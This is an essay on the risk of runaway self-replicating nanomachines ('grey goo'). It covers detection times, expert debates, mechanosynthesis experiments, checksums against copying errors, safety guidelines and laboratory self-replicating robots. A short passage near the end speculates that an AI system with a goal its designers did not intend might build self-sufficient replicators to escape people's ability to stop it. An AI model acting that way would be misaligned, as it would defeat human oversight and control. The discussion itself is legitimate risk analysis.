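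Freitas argues that the replicators' heat would reveal them. He considers a 1°C change across the bottom 100 metres of water clearly detectable, and calculates that 20,000 tonnes of replicators with τ = 1,000 seconds could cause it. By then they would have used less than a billionth of the available carbon. However, the heat flow in this calculation is 0.005 watts per square metre, and Freitas gives the Earth's natural heat flow as about 0.05, so monitors would have to detect a signal a tenth the size of the background. His other suggestion, sampling the sea floor, seems more promising, though the sampling would have to be kept up.

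Airborne replicators are the hardest case for his claim. They would get their carbon from carbon dioxide and their energy from sunlight, and would do their damage by blocking the Sun. Freitas calculates that the most dangerous version would have τ of about 2,750 seconds. If the machines did not need time to spread, they would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. The interval between the two is

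2,750 × ln(100) ≈ 12,700 seconds,

or about 3.5 hours. Freitas thought that the instruments of 2000 could detect a change of about 1 per cent in sunlight, so this is the warning they would give.

He hoped for better detection. Dust counters in computer-chip factories can register about ten particles in a cubic metre of air. If engineers could make counters that distinguished replicators from ordinary dust, they might detect the population at a hundred-millionth of its full size, which would still give only about 14 hours' warning. At the time of detection, each cubic metre of air would contain around five replicators and, in quiet countryside, some 20 million ordinary particles.

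Freitas's proposed clean-up might not finish in time either. Tiny machines that do not copy themselves would take off from a million sites and lower a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. He thinks other arrangements could do it in about 15 minutes. Either way, somebody would have to design the fleet, build it and station it around the world before the emergency.

The airborne scenario is less hopeless than these calculations imply, because two limits would slow the replicators. Carried by the wind from a single release site, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, so they could not darken the whole sky in two days. Once they began to shade one another, their growth would also stop being exponential. They would then need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air, which might give a clean-up fleet time to catch up. Still, 3.5 hours is very little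 warning.

Replicators that grew on rock would rely on sunlight and be much slower. Freitas calculates that they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, even if they covered the land in the best possible way. By then they would have turned the top centimetre of the land into machines. Anybody who regularly tested soil would have plenty of time to find them, so his claim is convincing in this case.

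### How much a warning is worth

When replicators grow exponentially, a more sensitive detector adds little warning time. Making it k times as sensitive adds only τ × ln k, where τ is the time the population takes to grow by a factor of e. For the airborne machines, a millionfold improvement in sensitivity adds about ten and a half hours.

The same is true of heat. Freitas describes 4°C of warming as near the threshold for immediate detection, but scientists now measure the planet's heat budget much more precisely. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the Earth's energy imbalance gives an average of 1.12 watts per square metre for 2013–25. The imbalance is the difference between the heat the planet takes in and the heat it gives off. Replicators that released 10¹⁶ watts would add about 20 watts per square metre. But with τ = 100 seconds, the heat they added would rise from 1 watt per square metre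 to 20 in five minutes, and a 13-year average is little evidence of what scientists could detect within hours.

Local hot spots would be detectable sooner. A tonne of such replicators would give off a gigawatt, as much as a large power station, and an infrared satellite might well detect it. The colony would then take 27 minutes to grow to ten million tonnes, if it had enough food nearby.

Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the whole Earth, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. Satellites and ocean instruments already measure the Earth's energy imbalance for other reasons, but *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), a yearly update by climate scientists, warns that political and funding decisions threaten these measurements.

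In May 2000 the programmer Hal Finney posted *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a critique of the paper, to an online mailing list. Finney (2000) praised Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but thought the 20-month scenario was absurd because it assumes that the replicators are trying not to be noticed. He argued that people would notice the loss of a city like New York long before they detected any warming.

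This is a good objection, and it applies even more strongly to a machine that is merely faulty. Physics does not make replicators stop at 4°C of warming. Unless their designers had set a heat limit, they would continue until they burned their food or boiled the water they worked in. Freitas's table shows that if the surface averaged 100°C, the last doubling could take as little as 12 days, even with his inflated energy figure.

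Finney found another of Freitas's scenarios more plausible, in which the Earth's average temperature rises to 300 K and the replicators finish consuming the biosphere in about seven months. In Freitas's model, that is 19°C of warming. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that people could physically endure at most about 12°C of warming across the planet, so everyone might die months before the replicators finished, leaving less than seven months to respond.

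Finney also disputed the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. He argued that Drexler's estimate was for systems whose designers did not care about saving energy, whereas anyone building a stealthy replicator would care a great deal. He noted that at 10 MJ per kilogram, the estimated time would fall from seven months to about three weeks.

Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, answered the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He agreed that the 20-month scenario did not make sense as a forecast, and explained that the paper was meant to set limits. But he maintained that early molecular machines would be less energy-efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve, and said he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast.

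Bradbury may be right that more efficient machines would replicate more slowly, but growth alone would take 20 months only if τ were about eight days, about 7,000 times Freitas's 100 seconds. If a tenfold saving in energy made the machines only ten times slower, the growth phase would still last less than a day.

Finney and Freitas disagreed most about defence. Finney complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and assumed that people could easily destroy whatever they found. To protect the world's plants and animals, Freitas imagines about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would visit each of their cells about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated applications of nanotechnology imaginable, but the replicators in the same paper are less efficient than green plants. He wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time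 anyone had built such a defence.

Bradbury replied that the paper assumed attackers and defenders had about the same level of technology, and admitted that it had perhaps not discussed this well. He said early replicators would be crude and hot, and existing instruments could look for their heat and the gases they gave off. He also argued that destroying a complicated machine takes much less energy than building one. Prepared defences should take days or weeks to deploy, so it would make little difference whether people had seven months or 20, though even 20 months might not help if nobody had prepared.

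That is a reasonable answer to the mismatch, but it depends on a long warning. Bradbury wrote that the 20-month figure first made him think everyone was doomed, and that he saw it as a wide margin of safety only after considering possible defences. If the real figure is nearer five weeks, and much less for replicators that don't limit their heat output, a defence that takes weeks to deploy has almost no margin. Finney's criticism is therefore stronger than he realised, because he accepted Freitas's figure for the mass of living matter.

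These calculations cannot show that anyone could build a replicator that would consume the biosphere in two years, or at all. When Finney brought up Drexler's most efficient designs, Bradbury replied that the big question was whether anyone could ever reach them, and that without a concrete path they were a pipe dream. The replicator would also have to digest every kind of living matter and build precise machinery from it, and Freitas expected it to be very hard to make. His methods are much better at ruling scenarios out. For instance, replicators that released all the energy in the biosphere within two hours would heat the Earth's surface to nearly 300°C and burn the biomass before they could finish consuming it.

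## Whether runaway replication could start by accident

Freitas expected a machine that could consume the biosphere to be very hard to make, which makes an accidental one seem unlikely. Drexler did worry about accidents at first. In 1986 he warned, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers" (quoted in Freitas, 2006, *Molecular Manufacturing*). An assembler is a machine that builds things by bringing molecules together in chosen positions. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology. His later view is convincing for factories, which a fault could hardly turn into grey goo, but it is less reassuring about machines deliberately built to survive outdoors.

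### Why a factory would not run wild

In Drexler's early designs, assemblers made more assemblers, as cells do. Even if one assembler placed a billion atoms a second, it would need about 19 million years to place 12 grams of carbon. Useful production therefore needs vast numbers of assemblers, and self-replication was the obvious way to get them.

Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, proposes a way to get rapid growth without self-sufficient assemblers. Tiny fabricators would sit inside a desktop factory, which Drexler describes as bulky and no more mobile than a desktop printer. The factory could make the parts for a second factory, and the two could make parts for two more, but only while people kept supplying designs and chemicals.

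Freitas quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package. A desktop factory has few of them.

| Capability | What grey goo would need | What the factory has |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | A way to travel through the environment | None |
| Shell | A thin barrier against stray chemicals and ultraviolet light | An ordinary casing |
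| Control | A complete set of blueprints and computers to read them | Instructions from outside |
| Metabolism | A way to break down whatever chemicals it meets into simple feedstock | None, since people supply refined chemicals |
| Fabrication | A way to turn feedstock into machinery | Fabricators that stop working when unplugged |

A fault is unlikely to give the factory a capability it lacks, though it can damage the ones it has. A broken printer, for example, may print nonsense, but it doesn't gain the ability to make ink from plants. The factory also has no von Neumann tape, a stored description of itself that it could copy and that a mutation could alter.

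In 2004, Drexler still thought that physics allowed runaway replicators, but the design had changed since 1986. He wrote that researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, and that factories did the same job more simply and efficiently. He concluded that nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator needs.

The point about incentives is weaker than the point about faults. People have reasons to want machines that work where nobody can supply them, which is why Ellery is designing a replicator for the Moon. A free-range replicator for cleaning up oil spills would have all five capabilities, so a single error might be enough to cause a disaster. The Center's statement that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo is true only if nobody builds machines like that.

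A machine's ability to copy itself is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two desktop factories, one that starts from acetylene gas and one that snaps together ready-made blocks from a cassette. Engineers could fairly easily design the block machine to copy itself. The acetylene machine would need perhaps 100 times as much mechanism to do the same, yet a hostile government would learn far more from capturing it.

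The Foresight Institute piece concludes from this that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. That is right about abuse but too strong for accidents, because runaway replication requires a machine that can copy itself. The block machine is safe because its closure is low, so it can copy itself only until the cassettes run out.

### Whether anyone can build an assembler

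The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley doubted that assemblers were possible. If he was right, grey goo made by molecular manufacturing could not start, either by accident or on purpose.

Smalley made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called "fat fingers", was that a machine steering a chemical reaction would have to control every atom near the reaction, typically between five and 15, and there is no room for that many fingers. The second, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would stick to the finger holding it and would not let go in the right place.

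Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and the two men argued about it in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Both bring reactive molecules together in the right position without gripping each atom. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but enzymes work in water, and he argued that this would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to build with. Drexler answered that his machines would press reactive molecules together mechanically, without enzymes or water.

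Living cells prove that molecular machines can build molecular machines, as the physicist Richard Jones accepts in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, but not that stiff, dry machines of Drexler's kind can do it.

Recent experiments from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, test part of the dispute directly. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* connects the work to more than two decades of their theory. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. The inverted version holds a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with tall molecules, and each molecule is both a probe for examining the chip and a tool for changing it.

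In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used tools that each carried a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. They removed two hydrogen atoms from a silicon chip to make a reactive site, took the cap off a tool and moved the chip towards it in steps smaller than an atom. After a bond formed, they pulled the chip and tool apart, and the carbon stayed on the chip in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). Three further steps, which placed a second pair beside the first and then lengthened both, worked between 84 and 97 per cent of the time. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

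Future Timeline (2026) suggests that this avoids the sceptics' objection, because the tool carries the carbon as part of its own structure and never has to pick it up. But the tool still has to release the carbon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon without preparing a site. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead, as Smalley might have predicted.

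However, Blue and colleagues then used a carbon atom instead of a germanium atom to hold the carbon pair, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts. The true failure rate could still be about 2 per cent, but the result suggests that chemists can control stickiness through design, at least with these few elements on this surface.

A replicator is still a long way off. The carbon experiments need an ultra-high vacuum and a temperature of 4 K, and each placement uses up a tool, which researchers have to replace. At the success rates that Cowie and colleagues report, a four-step run finishes without a mistake about 70 per cent of the time. If machines placed the 70 million atoms of Freitas's smallest replicator in pairs with 93 per cent success, more than two million placements would fail.

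AI may speed up the work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. But Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026), a sympathetic account of Drexler's ideas, still calls the molecular nanofactory a long-term goal. Earlier forecasts are also a reason for caution. In an interview published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Phoenix saw a reasonable probability that a project could work at the scale of a cubic micron (about 180 billion atoms in diamond) within five years, though not that it could produce a nanofactory soon.

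### Copying errors and checksums

If engineers do build replicators that carry their own descriptions, copying errors become a second way for an accident to start. People first argued about this in connection with space travel, a dispute that Wiley (2011) recounts in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that self-replicating probes could explore the whole galaxy quickly, so the absence of alien probes suggests that there are no advanced aliens. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that no wise civilisation would build such probes, because a mutated probe might escape the limits on its reproduction and its descendants might turn the galaxy's matter into more probes.

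Tipler had already conceded that mutation was a danger, but he thought engineers could build in restrictions that evolution never had. In Wiley's account, these could be so fundamental that any mutant would fail from the start, and "a simple checksum might suffice".

A checksum is a short number that a machine calculates from a longer piece of data. Before copying its description, a replicator would recalculate the checksum and stop if the result didn't match the stored value. If an error scrambles the data at random, a checksum of b bits will still match by chance once in 2ᵇ times.

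Suppose replicators make 7×10³² copies, which is how many of Freitas's smallest machines the carbon in the biosphere could supply on his figures. Suppose also that one copy in 1,000 has a flaw, which gives 7×10²⁹ flawed copies. The expected number that escape detection is

7×10²⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4×10¹⁰ with a 64-bit check, and

7×10²⁹ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 2×10⁻⁹ with a 128-bit check.

Eight extra bytes of memory therefore reduce the undetected errors from about 40 billion to a one-in-500-million chance of a single error. This is an extreme test, because that many replicators would already have consumed the biosphere. Among the roughly 6×10²⁰ machines in a tonne, even the 64-bit check would miss only 0.03 flawed copies on average, and most flawed copies would not work.

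The checker is the weak point because it can break too. Suppose the checker in one machine jams and approves everything. The machine's offspring do not inherit the jam. But if the machine also makes a copying error that deletes the checker from the description, its descendants will all lack a checker. Later errors can then accumulate, and one may remove the limit on reproduction.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that one machine in a trillion has a jammed checker, that one copy in 1,000 has a flaw, and that one flaw in a million deletes the checker but leaves the rest of the machine working. The expected number of lineages without a checker is then

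N × 10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = N × 10⁻²¹,

where N is the number of copies. For a tonne of replicators that is 0.6, and for the full 7×10³² copies it is 700 billion. The length of the checksum doesn't appear in the calculation, so lengthening it would not help. A second checker would help a great deal if the two never failed for the same reason, but machines built from one description may well share their faults.

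Wiley also compares runaway probes to cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take roughly 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime. If probes were only as reliable as cells, the chance of a runaway probe would be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's chance of getting cancer. By the same comparison, the risk would be much higher for tiny machines, because they would make far more copies. Producing a single tonne of Freitas's replicators would take as many copies as there are cell divisions in about 60,000 human lifetimes, and thousands of people in a group that size would get cancer.

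Some mutants might interfere with one another. Wiley describes Chyba and Hand's suggestion that mutated probes would prey on the others, but replies that predators could never catch probes spreading outwards at top speed. Predators might catch other replicators on Earth, since one replicator contains exactly the elements that another needs. But we can't rely on this to prevent runaway replication, because predators don't always keep the numbers of their prey low.

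Another safeguard is to make replicators too brittle to evolve. Freitas and Merkle think that small changes to a design should reliably produce a machine that doesn't work. Drexler argues that mechanical systems tend to be like this already. As Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* summarises his case, a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates small, uncoordinated changes and stays competitive after each one. Organisms meet this condition, but a machine with closely fitting parts usually stops working after such a change.

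Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* objects that evolution works on the instructions, not the hardware, so what matters is whether one workable set of instructions is a small change away from another. The objection is right about the simplest dangerous change, an error that raises a generation limit, because the new machine would be as well made as the old one. Brittleness would make it very hard for a replicator to evolve a new ability, such as digesting wood, but it would do little to protect the generation limit.

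### Four routes to a runaway replicator

A runaway replicator could come from a design fault, a mutation, a person who wanted one, or an AI system with a wrong goal.

| Route | What has to happen | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Design fault | Someone builds a replicator that can live outdoors and gets its limits wrong | Testing in a sealed laboratory, or not building such machines |
| Mutation | A replicator carries its own description, and an error removes a limit and survives | Encryption, several checkers, or instructions from outside |
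| Deliberate human construction | Someone with the skill and equipment wants a runaway replicator | Control of designs and equipment, monitoring, defences |
| Construction by an AI system | A capable system finds replicators useful for a goal its designers did not intend | Correcting the goal, or denying the system the means to build |

Both accidental routes require somebody to deliberately build a machine that can feed itself, or very nearly can, before an error could start runaway replication. This makes them less likely than they first appear. People can also avoid these routes by not building such machines, but that would not prevent somebody else from building a runaway replicator deliberately.

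Freitas is fairly relaxed about accidents, arguing that engineers try to make reliable products and companies fear lawsuits. He compares responding to an escaped replicator with fighting a fire. A small fire needs an extinguisher, a larger one sprinklers or a fire engine, and a forest fire thousands of people and fleets of aircraft. But fire brigades learned from a great many fires that did limited damage, whereas the first serious escape of a replicator might also be the first time anyone used the defences.

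Freitas worries more about deliberate construction than about accidents. He quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which thinks somebody could use grey goo for blackmail. It also mentions irresponsible hobbyists, since some people seem to enjoy the challenge of releasing something that copies itself. Freitas retells the journalist Clive Thompson's visit to an Austrian programmer who had put a free virus-making program online, which anybody could use without his skill. Thompson typed in a name and clicked a few boxes, and the program produced a virus that could wipe a hard drive.

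The same could happen with replicators. If one expert designed a free-range replicator and published the blueprint, less skilled people might need only a factory able to build it, perhaps a general-purpose molecular factory. The technology that makes accidental grey goo so unlikely could therefore make deliberate grey goo easier to create.

Drexler's argument about incentives is less reliable when applied to an AI system. He was thinking of engineers and investors, who would not spend years on an inefficient machine that nobody wanted to buy. A very capable AI system might find the engineering easy. It might also value machines that need no suppliers, because people could otherwise stop it by withholding supplies. But free-range replicators would be as inefficient for an AI system as for anyone else, and a system that already controlled factories might have no use for them. It is hard to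 say which consideration would matter more.

As a safeguard, Wiley suggests making each probe intelligent enough to recognise dangerously abnormal offspring. A machine of 70 million atoms would be too small for that much intelligence. A larger machine might have room for it, but its designers would then have to give that intelligence the right goals too.

### What experts have estimated

Experts have generally ranked deliberate misuse well ahead of accidents. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed ways humanity could end suddenly, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, an engineered pathogen fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. Bostrom said he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

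In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom informally surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.5 per cent chance that a nanotechnology accident would. For at least a billion deaths, the figures were 10 per cent for weapons and 1 per cent for accidents.

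These figures are mainly of historical interest. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and many of them cannot have been experts on molecular manufacturing. Even their lower figure, one in 200, is 40 times the probability at which the replicator in the earlier illustration did as much expected harm as robot weapons (one in 8,000), but it should not be treated as a measurement. The tenfold gap between the figures for weapons and accidents does, however, fit the engineering argument.

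Newer estimates of this kind are scarce. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave separate odds for AI and engineered pandemics but none for nanotechnology. He discussed it among other human-made risks, and put their combined chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 50. Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed atomically precise manufacturing, could not tell how useful policy research would be because there was too little agreement on whether it was feasible to build the technology. Any estimate of the chance of an accident would also depend on whether the technology is feasible.

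### Safeguards and their limits

The best-known safety rules are the Foresight guidelines, which the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing drew up in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, describe them in detail. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To achieve this, the guidelines recommend making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, giving them termination dates, and routing control signals so that no part works alone. Replicators should also leave an audit trail so that investigators can trace their origin.

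For machines that carry their own blueprints, the guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. Unlike a checksum, this protection works even if a jammed checker approves a bad copy, because a machine can't build anything from a scrambled blueprint.

Sending a replicator its instructions from outside is a stronger defence against mutation. In this design, called the broadcast architecture, the replicator carries out commands as they arrive and stores no complete description of itself that could be damaged and passed on. A garbled command may spoil the machines that receive it, but the next generation gets a fresh transmission. However, a mistake in the broadcast could reach every machine at once, and anyone who seized the transmitter would control all of them.

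*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposes putting the factory under central control. The factory would be a relatively large, self-contained manufacturing system that people could use widely, but with limits on what they could make. This addresses the problem of the published blueprint, provided that nobody breaks the controls or builds an unrestricted factory.

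The guidelines were voluntary, with suggested rewards for compliance, such as cheaper insurance, and a competitive disadvantage for anyone who refused. Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle then worked, was the first company to support them. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

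Freitas wants the law to ban every replicator that is not inherently safe. He considers a replicator inherently safe if it cannot survive mutation and does not compete with living things for resources. But he opposes banning all research into molecular manufacturing, arguing that such a ban would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences.

In support, Freitas quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds on an 1875 act that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in Britain. Reynolds writes that German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example proves little, since the missiles fell nearly 70 years after the act and governments can build rockets without private experimenters. Freitas's more general point, that a ban only careful people obey could give everyone else a head start, is still sound.

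None of these measures would stop a competent builder who wanted a runaway replicator. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* points out that safeguards against accidental grey goo do not eliminate the threat. Encryption might stop a thief from altering a stolen design, and the replicator's need for a vitamin not found outdoors might stop the thief from using it there. Somebody who designed a replicator from scratch could leave out both safeguards.

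## Laboratory machines and living organisms that copy themselves

Engineers are still far from being able to design, from scratch, a machine that can copy itself in the wild. The robots that have copied themselves in laboratories all used parts made by people. Bacteria have been copying themselves in nature for more than three billion years, mostly from simple chemicals, yet they have not consumed the planet. Both facts are reassuring up to a point, though for different reasons.

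### The parts a factory can't make for itself

In the summer of 1980, a team in California studied how to build a factory on the Moon that could copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which Freitas co-edited, reports the results. The factory would begin as a 100-ton "seed" that mined lunar soil and made its own weight in new machinery every year. Its doubling time of about a year would be similar to that of Binder's automated economy.

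A lunar factory would have to make the parts that von Neumann's first design was supplied with, so much of the study's chapter on *Feasibility* is about closure. It divides closure into matter, energy and information. The factory has to make and assemble every part, generate enough power to do so, and control the whole process. Whatever it can't provide itself has to come from outside.

Closing a gap usually means adding a machine, and the new machine has parts of its own. Suppose that making each part calls for m new parts on average. A design that starts with P parts then ends with

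P · (1 + m + m² + …) = P / (1 − m).

If m is 0.5, the parts list doubles, and if m is 0.9, it becomes ten times as long. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends and full closure is impossible. The team thought a finite list was plausible because human industry as a whole already makes all of its own machines, but the smallest self-sufficient set of machines was unknown.

Raw materials raise a similar problem. The mass of soil that the factory has to process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of machinery is

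R = O / (E · I),

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93. Lunar soil is about 13 per cent iron, so a machine that was half iron would need only 4 kg of soil per kilogram for its iron. But copper makes up just 14 parts per million. If the machine were 1 per cent copper, it would need about 750 kg of soil for that alone.

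The scarcest element therefore determines how much soil must be processed. The team calculated that a factory using the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process nearly three tonnes of soil for each kilogram of machinery, while one designed around 18 elements would need 45 kg. In both cases the first 90 per cent of the material required 14 kg of soil or less, and nearly all the work went into the remaining 10 per cent. The team suggested that sending the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth as "vitamins" might be more economical.

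Borgue and Hein (2020) later proposed a much less ambitious design in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, a small spacecraft that could replicate about 70 per cent of its mass and would carry its microchips with it.

Machines with 70 or even 96 per cent closure can multiply only until they run out of the parts they cannot make, while full closure removes this limit. If c is the share of its mass that a machine can make for itself, a mass V of the missing parts is enough for machines with a total mass of V / (1 − c). A kilogram of these parts is therefore enough for 3.3 kg of machines at 70 per cent closure, 25 kg at 96 per cent and 100 kg at 99 per cent.

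Closure depends on a machine's surroundings as well as its design. A robot that cannot make microchips has low closure on the Moon, but in a city it might be able to take them from other machines.

### Robots that build robots

The NASA team proposed testing a replicator in four phases:

- **Phase A:** a robot builds a copy of itself from supplied parts and copies its program into the new robot. The copy then has to build a copy of its own, which the team called the Fertility Test.
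- **Phase B:** the robot also builds useful products from supplied parts.
- **Phase C:** the robot gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts.
- **Phase D:** the robot gets only soil and ore.

More than 40 years later, most laboratory work is still at Phase A.

Freitas and Merkle's account of early replicators includes a robot that assembled copies of itself from four complex parts that people had laid out in known places. It steered by following lines on the floor and took 135 seconds per copy. Each copy switched itself on 20 seconds later and began the same procedure. If every robot had kept copying itself at that rate, one would have become about 100 million within an hour. The robot's doubling time was far shorter than a bacterium's, but it was harmless because people had to build and set out every part.

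The best-known example is from Cornell University. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots made of motorised cubes, each about 10 cm wide, with electromagnets on its faces and the complete program for replication inside. According to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), an account from the university, a stack of four cubes bent over and set its top cube on the table. It then fetched more cubes from "feeding stations" and added them to the new stack, which helped by standing itself up. The robots drew their power from the table and could replicate only if the experimenters supplied more cubes.

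Robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are made of voxels, small identical blocks that carry power and data. In principle, a robot can choose whether to add voxels to a structure, to another robot of its own size or to a bigger robot. In *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures*, an MIT News account of work published in 2022, the laboratory's director Neil Gershenfeld says the robots were "almost — but not quite" able to make another robot that walked away. The joints between voxels were still too weak.

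*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots that grow and repair themselves. Their modules are motorised bars, each 28 cm long when contracted, with magnets at both ends. Six bars joined up and folded into a tetrahedron. It then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. One robot shed a dead bar and replaced it, and another helped a flat arrangement of bars become a tetrahedron like itself.

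A person controlled the bars throughout, on a course with a ledge and an obstacle placed to help them fold. To see how much the operator mattered, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes, and no tetrahedron formed in any of them. They argue that one would have formed eventually, since the shape is possible, and conclude that the bars could grow even if they acted at random. That may be true, but the chance per run is probably no more than about 0.15 per cent, given that none formed in 2,000.

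The newest robots have produced complete copies of themselves. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal" from a single type of module, which contains two motors, a battery and a small computer. The seal collected five loose modules one at a time until it had ten. The new five folded into shape and broke away as a second seal, which could move on its own. But a human operator steered the parent to each module and judged by eye whether it had attached. Each robot copied itself successfully once, and no copy has yet tried to make another, which is what NASA's Fertility Test requires.

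Living cells have got further than machines at copying themselves. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) studied xenobots, small clusters of frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. They put 12 clusters of about 3,000 cells each into a dish with some 60,000 loose stem cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and over five days the larger piles grew into new swimming clusters. No clusters formed in dishes that held only loose cells.

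Researchers then moved the offspring to a new dish with fresh cells. In four of five trials the process lasted one generation, and in the fifth it lasted two. The offspring got smaller each time, until they were too small to swim. Using an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, the researchers found that C-shaped parents gathered bigger piles, and the process then lasted up to four generations. However, the C-shaped parents produced round offspring. The clusters have no description of their own shape to pass on, so they lack the part of von Neumann's scheme that lets a design change persist.

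| Replicator | What people supplied | Who or what controlled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Motorised cubes and power | A program in each cube | A copy of a four-cube robot |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Living stem cells | Nobody | One or two generations, or up to four from C-shaped parents |
| MIT voxel robots, 2022 | Voxels with power and data links | A program | No working copy at that time |
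| Columbia bars, 2025 | Motorised bars | A human operator | Growth, repair and help for another robot |
| Columbia seal and trilobite, 2026 | Modules with motors, batteries and computers | A human operator | One copy of each |

A simple ratio shows how far these machines are from bacteria. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (Chirikjian, 2022) defines the degree of self-replication as the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of its parts. NASA's team imagined a robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. If the parts are judged by the most complicated one supplied, that robot scores about 1. A bacterium, which builds itself from small molecules, might score in the millions. Chirikjian puts existing artificial replicators at tens or hundreds, but even that seems high for the seal, which scores 5 if each module counts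 as one part.

Hod Lipson, who worked on both the Cornell cubes and the Columbia robots, points out in Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* that runaway replication isn't an issue for such robots, because people have to make their parts. He accepts that future robots might make parts from materials that other robots had collected, and thinks their designers would then have to make sure that the robots' values matched human ones.

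### Why bacteria have not buried the Earth

Bacteria are much better replicators than any robot. Suppose a bacterium weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg and doubles every 20 minutes. To match the Earth's mass of 6×10²⁴ kg, it needs

n = log₂(6×10²⁴ / 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 132 doublings,

which take 44 hours. Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* (1969) gives the time as a single day, but after 24 hours the bacteria would weigh only about 4,700 tonnes.

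Real bacteria would stop multiplying long before the end of this calculation. A litre of laboratory broth supports very roughly a gram of bacteria, or 10¹² cells. A single cell reaches that number after 40 doublings, in a little over 13 hours, and then the food runs out. Even if the bacteria could eat every other living thing, they would have to convert rock and molten iron into new cells to keep growing for the last 11 hours.

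Outdoors, bacteria run short of nutrients much sooner. Chirikjian points out that a bacterium's nutrients can themselves be complicated molecules, such as amino acids and sugars, and that it also needs trace metals and plenty of water. Some bacteria can make everything from much simpler ingredients, but they still need phosphorus, nitrogen and iron. Large areas of the open ocean have so little iron that adding some produces a plankton bloom.

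Waste also limits growth. *E. coli* growing quickly on sugar releases acetic acid, and the buildup slows the bacteria down. Yeast in a wine vat eventually stops growing because of the alcohol it produces.

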